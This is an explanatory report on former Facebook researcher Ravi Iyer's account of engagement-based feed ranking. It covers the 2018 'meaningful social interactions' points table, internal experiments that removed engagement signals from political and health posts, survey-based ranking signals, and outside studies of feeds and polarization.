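# Ravi Iyer's public account of working on integrity and ranking at Facebook

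## Iyer's work at Facebook and how its feed ranked posts

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist who worked at Facebook (now Meta) for more than four years and has since written and spoken at length about his experience there. He now runs the Neely Center, an institute for ethical leadership at the University of Southern California. Facebook ordered posts largely by how much engagement it expected them to draw, meaning activity a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent. Iyer's central claim is that this gave publishers and politicians a reason to be divisive. In *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, he calls content moderation, the judging of individual posts against rules, "a band-aid rather than a long-term solution" and favors changing the product's design.

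### The jobs at Facebook

Iyer came to Facebook from academic psychology and a start-up. According to his USC Marshall School staff profile, *Ravi Iyer*, he has a doctorate in social psychology and was co-founder and first chief data scientist of Ranker.com, which publishes crowdsourced lists. He had also built YourMorals.org, a website that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes as the foundation of his own moral psychology research.

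Iyer was a data science manager, research manager and product manager at Facebook, according to *Ethically Designing Social Media*, the David Eccles School of Business' account of a talk he gave at the University of Utah. At a technology company, data scientists typically design and interpret experiments, researchers survey and interview users, and product managers decide what a team will build, so Iyer saw how ranking was both measured and changed.

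The dates of Iyer's time at Facebook are less firm. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that he was there for "about four and a half years", and the USC profile gives no years. He had left by 2 August 2023, when *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) gave the Neely Center as his employer. He must therefore have arrived by early 2019, and may have arrived a good deal earlier. These dates don't establish whether he was at Facebook in January 2018, when the company made the ranking change that matters most to his story, but he was there for much of the aftermath.

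In the podcast *A World Without Caesars* (DiResta, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), Iyer says he started at Meta "working on polarization". Haidt, introducing Iyer's essay, says Iyer also worked on the civic integrity team. "Integrity" was Facebook's name for its efforts to reduce harms on the platform such as misinformation, bullying and incitement. Iyer also worked on break-the-glass measures, which are temporary design changes a platform makes in a crisis. How long he spent on each is unclear.

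### How the feed put posts in order

Most Facebook users have far more posts waiting than they will ever scroll through, so the order of the posts determines which ones they see. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), explains how Facebook ranks posts by following an imaginary user, Juan, as he opens the app.

The system first collects the posts that Juan's friends, Groups and Pages have shared with him since his last visit, along with earlier ones he never got to. A post he has already seen can also return if it has since started a conversation among his friends. A typical user has more than a thousand of these candidate posts. After making initial predictions, the system checks whether any integrity measures should apply to each post, and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. The smaller pool lets Facebook use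 more powerful neural networks for the main scoring pass.

In that pass, separate models estimate how likely Juan is to like a given post, comment on it, share it and so on. He might be more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way, so the system combines the estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass adjusts the order for variety, so that Juan doesn't get one video after another. All of this happens while the app loads.

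The merging step is where the argument about engagement lies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, reconstructed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), using Facebook's public descriptions and leaked internal documents. In its simplest form:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + … and so on for each action

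or, more compactly, **score = Σ wₐ × P(a)**, where P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this post, and wₐ is the weight that Facebook attaches to that action. Facebook then adjusted the total for affinity, a measure of how close the user is to the person who posted.

Machine-learning models use records of past behaviour to produce the probabilities separately for every user and every post, while people set the weights by hand. An engineer decides how many likes a comment is worth, and the effect on posts about politics or gardening then depends on how people behave. The engineer never has to tell the system to favour one topic over the other.

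Facebook also used signals other than engagement to rank posts. Lada and colleagues say that it surveyed users on whether a post had been worth their time and used the answers in ranking. Meta's more recent description of its feed mentions over 100 prediction models, some of which estimate whether a post is problematic and should appear lower down. Iyer grants that such quality signals exist, but says in the interview with Hendrix that "the dominant terms in ranking are still engagement, have always been engagement". Meta's own list of models gives him some support. It groups them by how well they identify valuable posts, and the group Meta uses most consists mainly of predictions of actions such as clicking, sharing and watching. The prediction of whether a post will be worth the user's time is in a lower group. But Meta doesn't publish weights in that list, so nobody outside the company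 can work out how much engagement counts relative to quality.

### The January 2018 change

The weights became public for one period. On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, by showing more posts from friends and family and fewer from professional publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, Hagey and Horwitz reported a further reason from internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were posting less of their own material, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using the site.

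The change centered on a points table. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare with no text added. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 report for CNN, Metz took the definition of "significant" from an internal note of December 2017, which required at least five distinct tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. Metz's report and the *Journal*'s disagree on one entry, a reply accepting an event invitation, which is worth 15 points in Metz's version and 30 in the *Journal*'s.

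Some of this predated 2018. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, date the fivefold weight on emoji reactions to 2017. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change" because the company had already been counting likes, comments and shares.

Facebook settled on these weights in little more than a month. According to the December 2017 note, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments to predict how many further posts people would write. The weights were therefore based partly on what users said they valued and partly on what kept them posting. Not all the survey answers supported the final weights. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared,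 because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. People also cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Metz quotes Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, who found the research limited because the note doesn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments.

Any calculation with these figures needs caution, because the leaked numbers may not be exactly those that the live system multiplied. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system for measuring the change's success, with the feed then organised to produce as much of the measured quantity as possible. Narayanan treats them as the weights in the ranking formula itself, and calls his version his "best understanding". The two readings lead to much the same feed.

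By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked, slowing the fall in comments and raising the number of daily users. Publishers soon complained that it rewarded their most divisive material, and staff repeatedly revised the weights. According to Narayanan, Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020. The company also planned to cut the weight on the angry reaction, by then 1.5 as well, to zero that autumn. Comments kept their high weight at least into the first half of that year.

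### Two posts scored

Suppose the feed has to choose between two posts for the same user, a calm notice of a local clinic's flu vaccination hours and a political post written to provoke. The table uses the points from early 2018. The probabilities are invented, but their size is realistic, since Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

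| Predicted action | Points | Health notice: probability | Health notice: score | Political post: probability | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.80% | 0.0080 | 0.30% | 0.0030 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.08% | 0.0040 | 0.30% | 0.0150 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.10% | 0.0050 | 0.10% | 0.0050 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.02% | 0.0060 | 0.30% | 0.0900 |
| Total | | 1.00% | 0.0230 | 1.00% | 0.1130 |

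On average, each post would get one action for every hundred times it appears, so the two would tie if every action counted the same. Under the 2018 points, the political post scores almost five times as high, and about 80% of its score comes from comments. The notice could match that score through likes alone only if nearly one in ten viewers liked it. Even if the discount for strangers reduced the political post's total to 0.3 of its value and left the notice at full value, the political post would still lead by 0.0339 to 0.0230.

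The formula gives a five-word comment 30 points whether it thanks the author or insults them, so a ranking system with no rule about politics could favour a political quarrel. The invented probabilities are based on the assumption that provocative posts attract more comments than calm ones, which would have to be checked against data.

### What the account rests on

Iyer's story draws on his own memory, leaked documents, press reports and papers he co-wrote. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, disclosed the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents first, and a consortium of 17 news organisations later obtained the redacted set. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the files in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, on the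 news site Gizmodo, after independent experts reviewed them. The published record is incomplete even on the points table, as Gizmodo withheld two parts of an internal series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about Meta.

These sources are not fully independent of each other. While interviewing Iyer, Hendrix remarked that Haugen's leaks had brought Iyer's own work to light. Iyer's essay also cites leaked experiments as evidence. In the same interview, Iyer and Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed a paper that grew out of a day-long, off-the-record workshop with people from several platforms. The paper lists public evidence for each of its propositions, and Stray says "quite a lot" of it comes from the Haugen documents. A finding that appears in an Iyer essay, a newspaper and a research paper may therefore come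 from a single internal memo. The workshop adds some independent evidence, since staff of other companies reported similar patterns, but its rules prevent readers from learning which companies.

Iyer tends to describe his own part modestly and in general terms, as in "I was a part of many efforts to reform the design of these systems". He describes results using "we", as in "We removed incentives for anger reactions", which can mean his team, the integrity staff as a whole, or Facebook. The change to angry reactions was part of a company-wide revision of the points table, which employees discussed with the communications department before settling on zero points for an angry reaction. Another proposal, to stop boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, reached Zuckerberg in 2020 through Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such fixes. Iyer may have contributed to either, but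 his use of "we" is not evidence that he designed or ran a particular experiment, and he says himself that "many people made efforts".

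## What engagement signals measure and what they reward

In the interview with Hendrix, Jonathan Stray calls engagement "an ambiguous signal" because a click doesn't show what the person thought of the post after reading it. Iyer makes the same argument. He told DiResta and colleagues that the photo from a night out that draws the most comments may well be great, but that health information is "meant to be boring", and a long dispute beneath it may mean the information is poor.

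Likes are not much easier to interpret. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the workshop paper Iyer co-wrote, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The user may care about the awards, the artist or the dress.

Ambiguity alone would only make ranking less accurate. Iyer's claim also requires the errors to favor worse posts, and the paper collects evidence that they do. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that political posts about the opposing side were particularly effective at drawing comments and reactions, above all angry ones. That supports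 the assumption behind the two invented posts scored earlier, though a study of existing posts can't fully separate readers' tastes from the effects of ranking.

### How ranking changes what people publish

Iyer is more concerned with how ranking changes what publishers produce. When ranking spreads the posts that draw comments, publishers see from their numbers which posts did well and make more like them. More divisive posts are then available for the next day's feed, even for users who never comment. Iyer describes this as "effectively paying people with attention".

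His main example is Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, who emailed a senior Facebook official in the fall of 2018 to complain about that January's ranking change. He pointed to the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". According to Hagey and Horwitz, it drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

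BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Peretti also admitted that his company published material it thought was bad, and Facebook's data scientists cited his email in a memo in which they warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If true, this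 would also affect voters who had never used Facebook.

This is testimony, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Parties may also prefer to blame an algorithm for attacks they chose to make. In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in fall 2017, but the conflict itself could explain much of the increase.

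Facebook rejected the broader charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with it. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *Facebook staffers fault own products*, the company also argued that the change reduced time spent on Facebook, which a company trying only to increase use would not have wanted.

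Stone's point is fair but addresses a different complaint, since ranking can reward parties for sharpening divisions it didn't create. The fall in time spent is better evidence for Facebook's motives. Still, Facebook meant the change to increase comments and other interactions, which Peretti and the parties said they were trying to get.

The evidence on whether users liked the change is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in repeated surveys in summer 2018 many users felt their feeds had got worse, although according to one internal memo people valued the posts shared by close connections. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5% compared with a holdout, a group of users whom Facebook kept on the old ranking. A holdout is normally better evidence of cause than a survey, but this one would miss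 the harm Peretti described, because both groups were reading publishers who had already adapted to the new ranking.

### Unwanted posts and very active users

Iyer also thinks divisive feeds are bad for business, because people dislike much of what they see. He told DiResta and colleagues that 70% of Facebook users see content they want to see less of, often several times per session and within the first five minutes of scrolling. He credits the figure to "one study" but gives no author, date or sample, and the workshop paper doesn't cite it, so the figure rests on his word. The detail about sessions suggests the study was internal Facebook research, but that is a guess.

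Even if the 70% figure is right, it is a share of people, not of posts. It would include someone who saw fifty good posts and one bad one, and the bad one might just have been dull.

In the essay on Haidt's reforms, Iyer also cites a leaked Facebook document showing that "a small set of users" wrote nearly half of all uncivil comments. The essay doesn't name the document, give the size of the group, or say that its members were unusually active, though outside research makes it likely that they were. Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis observed 52 million Facebook users and found that the top 3% produced 52% of likes, shares, reactions and comments, according to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*. If commenting alone is that concentrated, a small group would write about half of the uncivil comments even if its members were no ruder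 per comment than anyone else.

Their activity also feeds the ranking models, which are trained on what people do and so are influenced most by the most active users. Iyer notes that, without an effective downvote, people who challenge an uncivil user make that user more visible.

### Asking people about posts

Iyer distinguishes what people want, as shown by what they consume, from what they "want to want", which is what they say they prefer when asked. In surveys, people often say they would like more informative posts, even when they click more on worse ones. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have tended to trust behavior over survey answers because what people say may not predict what they do. Iyer thinks feeds should give those answers more weight than they do now.

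To use a content-level survey in ranking, a platform asks a sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Engineers train a model on the answers, using information about the post, the user and past engagement. The model can then predict how any user would answer about any post, including the great majority who never saw the survey, and the system adds that prediction to the score with a weight of its own:

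**score = Σ wₐ × P(a) + wₛ × P(worth your time)**

In the earlier example, the vaccination notice scored 0.0230 on engagement and the political post scored 0.1130. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the notice worthwhile and a 45% chance for the political post. If wₛ is 0.1, the political post still ranks higher, by 0.158 to 0.083. If wₛ is 1, the notice ranks higher, by 0.623 to 0.563. The order flips at a weight of 0.6. A company can therefore survey its users and build a good model, but engagement will still determine the order of the feed if wₛ is too small, which is roughly Iyer's complaint.

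Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using such surveys. A random sample also gives quiet users the same chance to be heard as very active ones. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with whether users keep coming back over the long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

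The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Many give nearly everything a four or five out of five, so YouTube has offered choices up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out.

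A company can also choose its survey question to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but it weakens the idea that a survey simply lets users decide.

Surveys also require work that clicks don't. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary on feed design, describes survey use in recommendations as "far from pervasive". Companies have to write and test the questions, collect enough answers to be statistically useful, and avoid annoying people with interruptions.

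### Why broader surveys barely moved

Companies have had much less success with user-level surveys, which ask about a person's wellbeing or satisfaction with the whole product. A content-level survey asks about one post, so a model can learn which posts get good answers, and companies can immediately use its predictions in ranking. A person's wellbeing also depends on work, health, family and other apps, and changing a weight in one feed's ranking affects only a small part of it.

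Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the typical effect of ranking changes on broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarization is below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 with 80% power at 5% significance takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare the January ranking change with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general wellbeing.

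User-level questions can work when they are narrow. Meta regularly asked people whether they had experienced bullying, nudity or other specific problems in the previous seven days. In 2020 Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying, but not how common it was. So how specific a question is seems to matter more than whether it mentions a post.

Iyer concludes that people should stop debating whether social media as a whole harms wellbeing or increases polarization, since studies will keep producing null results, and should work on outcomes that ranking demonstrably changes. This is practical advice for a product team, but it leaves the null results unexplained. The measure may be insensitive, the experiment may have missed changes in what publishers write, or the effect may be small.

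### Controls for rejecting a post

Iyer's essay says Meta also added interface elements to let users flag posts they "engaged with but didn't like", or liked without engaging. The clearest example is the small X in the corner of a post, which hides it and prompts the system to show fewer like it. A July 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that Facebook combined surveys with actions such as hiding and reporting to predict what each person would not want to see. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), Facebook announced a test of a more prominent hide option, which launched fully that September, but added that engagement would remain "one of many types of signals". According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, users can now also press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily change the score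 of a post and similar ones.

Few people use any controls. Stray puts the share at 1% or 2% of users, and a 2022 Facebook analysis found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. But rare signals can still train a model. Facebook used this feedback to predict whether someone would dislike a post and added the prediction to ranking, which presumably benefited mostly people who had never given such feedback. "Worth your time" ratings rose 3.3%, ratings for useful political discussion rose 4.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

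Organized groups can abuse these tools by hiding or reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms cap how much hides and reports count. Iyer also doesn't want to rely on complaints alone. In the talk reported by the David Eccles School of Business, he argued for prompting people to say which posts they appreciate.

### The case for engagement

Companies rank by engagement partly because it benefits them, but Stray argues that it often benefits users too. Someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In 2020 experiments, such feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Workshop participants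 also found that high-effort actions, such as longer comments, tended to be the most valuable for retention, so Facebook's 30 points for a "significant" comment made some business sense.

People return to a product out of habit as well as because they value it, so retention is only partial evidence of value. A leaked Facebook experiment provides more direct evidence. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), when a researcher turned off the feed's ranking for some users, those users hid 50% more posts and spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting. The extra hiding suggests that ranking had been filtering out many posts people didn't want, and the extra scrolling illustrates how time spent can rise because a product has got worse. Neither result isolates the effect of engagement signals, because the normal feed also used quality signals.

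### What Twitter users said they wanted

In their audit, Milli and colleagues tested Iyer's distinction on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told to treat the two sets differently.

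The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet readers liked the engagement-ranked selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They clearly preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18. This fits a narrower version of Iyer's claim, that engagement is a tolerable guide to what people want in general but a poor one in politics. Smitha Milli, who co-wrote the audit, also co-wrote the workshop paper with Iyer, but the audit has its own data. According to Northwestern University (2026), a more recent experiment on Bluesky, led by William Brady around the 2024 US election, also found that engagement ranking amplified outrage and political content, while chronological and more diversified feeds still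 gave users a positive experience.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side, so people asked for their considered preferences may want to hear less from their opponents. The new feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the opposing side. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either group compared with engagement ranking.

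The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those less hostile toward opponents. This greatly reduced the hostile tweets without showing readers more tweets from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgment of what makes a better feed as well as on the users' answers.

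## Experiments that reduced engagement optimization

Milli and colleagues could rearrange only about twenty tweets per person, but Facebook could change the ranking weights in its own feed for some users and compare them with everyone else. It did so repeatedly from 2019 to 2022. These tests are the best evidence for Iyer's claim that engagement signals did harm. Most of the results became public through leaked documents and press reports, often as one or two percentages without a sample size or margin of error.

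### Downstream engagement and angry reactions

In the earlier example, a post's score depended on what one user was likely to do with it. The live system also had a term called "downstream MSI", which raised the score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share the post. A user might therefore see a post near the top of the feed mainly because it was likely to start arguments among other people.

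Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this term for posts about politics and health helped limit false content in early tests. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020, and integrity staff wanted to extend it to other posts. According to Anna Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing that, but Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Such a tradeoff was likely, because MSI was largely a count of comments, reactions and reshares, and the change was meant to stop rewarding posts for attracting comments and reshares.

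Staff working on countries at risk of violence had a practical reason to want the wider change. The software that identified political posts missed many of them in those countries, so a fix limited to political posts would not have covered them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, describes a one-month test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the US. One group would have the downstream sharing term removed for all posts, two would get limits on reshare chains, and a fourth would be the control. The plan refers to "proven effects on misinformation" from the earlier change but doesn't give their size, and it contains no results of its own.

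When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Users were as active as before. That suggests Facebook had been rewarding anger for no business benefit, at least by then. The weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5, so the result can't show how much harm the original weight did, or how much removing it in 2018 would have reduced activity.

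### Comments and shares on political posts

The largest of these changes came after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the US while testing different ways to rank it. That August, they added that some tests would put "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Facebook went further and removed "all weight" from those two predictions, according to an internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*.

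Visits to Facebook fell by 0.18%. "Anger" reactions to political posts fell by more than half, and people encountered less bullying, misinformation and graphic content. The Taiwanese journalist 何's summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, *【社群平台治理挑戰】華爾街日報揭露 臉書一度採取激進手段「靜音」政治和健康類內容*, puts the fall in those "anger" reactions at nearly half. It also reports that views of political posts fell by almost a third, comments on them by two-thirds, and "anger" reactions across the whole platform by 25%.

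Some of the drop in angry reactions came from people seeing fewer political posts. But if views fell by a third and angry reactions by half, the political posts people still saw drew about 25% fewer angry reactions per view. Comments per view fell by half, which was almost inevitable once Facebook stopped favoring posts likely to draw comments. The declines in bullying and misinformation are more informative because the change didn't target either directly.

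Angry reactions also seem to have been concentrated on political posts. If the whole 25% platform-wide drop in angry reactions came from political posts, and those posts lost about half of theirs, they must have been drawing roughly half of all angry reactions on Facebook. Yet by Meta's figures, political content made up about 6% of what US users saw around the 2020 election and under 3% two years later. This arithmetic is rough, but it fits the narrower version of Iyer's claim, that engagement is a particularly bad guide in politics.

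Removing comments and reshares from the invented political post's score cuts it from 0.1130 to 0.0180, below the vaccination notice's 0.0230. If Facebook also removes them from the notice's score, the notice falls to 0.0120 and the political post ranks higher again, unless more than 40% of the political post's emoji reactions are angry ones, which no longer earn points.

Facebook also changed other signals during these tests. Stepanov and Gupta say the company gave more weight to predictions of negative feedback on political posts, and the Wall Street Journal reports that it began favoring posts users considered worth their time. The results therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from removing engagement signals and how much came from their replacements. In July 2022 Facebook applied the lower emphasis on comments and shares to users worldwide.

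In 2021, the journalists Klepper and Seitz reported, based on internal documents, that a similar move away from engagement-based ranking for health posts cut misinformation by 12% and negative interactions by 7%. Facebook's "worth your time" survey test on political posts also produced a 12% result, but it was a separate test.

At the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, participants from two more platforms said they also used modified ranking for political and health content. Participants from several companies had found that the conflict between engagement and quality was worse on those subjects. The paper doesn't name the two platforms, so outsiders can't check what they changed or what happened next.

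### Removing quality signals

Facebook also ran the opposite test, the "minimum integrity holdout", which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals, so engagement had more influence over the order of posts. The most important signals were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

Iyer and Stray describe the result differently in their interview with Hendrix. Stray says that people without the quality signals used Facebook less. Iyer says that removing the protections brings "a short-term hit" to engagement and business metrics but a benefit over two years. The paper they wrote together resolves the difference. After one month, users with fewer quality signals were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

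Iyer seems to have misspoken, because his next point only makes sense if the directions are reversed. He says it is hard to persuade a company to accept something "bad for their current metrics" on the grounds that it will be good in two years, which describes keeping or adding quality signals. The usual timetable for experiments makes persuasion even harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and judge a team's work over six to twelve months. A benefit that takes two years to appear would come too late to count in either assessment.

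YouTube saw the same pattern over a shorter period. Three weeks after it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

The Facebook result is good evidence that short tests can mislead a company about its own interests. It is weaker evidence about political division, because the signals with the largest effects concerned clickbait and ad farms, and people may leave a feed full of junk for reasons unrelated to politics. The paper takes the two-year decline from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz and doesn't say how large it was. The result also doesn't show that the 0.18% loss of visits in the political test would have turned into a gain.

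### Demoting politics as a whole

In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board decided that changing the signals wasn't enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they were tired of constant accusations of bias and censorship and chose the most drastic of a range of options, telling staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

The results were much worse. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. User complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising product fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change. Staff had warned in an internal presentation, quoted by Techdirt, that most users wanted at least as much political content as they were already getting, and that their main complaints were about divisiveness and misinformation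 within it. The share of US users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60%.

An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion would have a "high and inefficient cost", according to The Washington Times (2023). Meta had planned to launch the demotion in summer 2022, before the US midterm elections, but Zuckerberg and the board reportedly stopped it after seeing the US test results. Meta returned to a more gradual approach, which it kept until it reversed course in January 2025.

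Iyer distinguishes between changing incentives and suppressing a topic. Suppose a newspaper can publish either a careful report on a tax bill or a provocative post about the people who support it. If Facebook stops counting predicted comments, the provocative post loses much of its advantage and the newspaper has more reason to publish the report. If Facebook demotes everything about taxes, both posts lose reach and the newspaper gains nothing by choosing the report. Iyer told Hendrix that the aim should be to "incentivize higher quality political content" and not just remove what is there. In comments reported by 何, he welcomed Meta's move away from engagement for politics but said that having employees decide which speech is good or bad would create more problems.

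The distinction is less clear in practice, because taking comments and shares out of the ranking for political posts, but not for other posts, also put political posts at a disadvantage against everything else in the feed. That is probably why their views fell by almost a third. Stepanov and Gupta justified the worldwide launch by calling the change "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content" people saw. Iyer would respond by adding quality signals strong enough for good political posts to regain their place, but Facebook's results don't show that it achieved this.

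Some publishers reportedly switched to sensational crime coverage after finding that political and health stories no longer spread. This supports Iyer's view that publishers follow the ranking, but it also shows a problem with fixing one topic at a time, because publishers can move to another topic where provocative stories still spread.

Publishers who kept covering politics lost much of their audience. Courier Newsroom published 14.5% more articles in October 2022, yet its reach on Facebook fell 42.5%. An outside study, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), found that reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. It also found that reactions fell especially sharply for low-quality sources, whereas Meta found that trusted publishers lost more. But Meta counted views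 during a demotion that it later abandoned, while the outside researchers counted reactions over several years and several policies. A ranking system that stops favoring posts likely to provoke people could reduce reactions to low-quality outlets faster than it reduces their views.

### Outside experiments on polarization

Facebook's tests measured angry reactions, misinformation and visits. The published results don't show whether people came to dislike their political opponents less. Researchers call this dislike affective polarization, to distinguish it from disagreement about issues.

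Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes three experiments that academics working with Meta ran around the 2020 US presidential election. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, another put Facebook and Instagram feeds in chronological order, and the third cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. All three changed what people saw, but not their measured political attitudes, including polarization.

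Removing reshares sharply cut political news and news from untrustworthy sources, but raised the share of uncivil content. The chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half, but raised the share of material from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook, because it removed quality signals along with engagement signals. Iyer recommends a different change from either of these, which is to stop rewarding predicted comments and shares while keeping or strengthening quality signals.

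Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Talia Stroud, who helped lead the academic team, said that was "not the statement we would make". The experiments covered a few months at the end of a long campaign, and Facebook had emergency "break-the-glass" measures running at the time, so even the comparison group's feed was ranked more cautiously than usual. Still, the results gave reason to doubt that a different feed would quickly make people less hostile.

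A study published in *Science* in November 2025 did find that changing people's feeds affected how they felt about the opposing party. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered feeds on X without the company's help. Becker (2025) recounts in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* that a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed 1,256 participants more or fewer of them. After about a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience.

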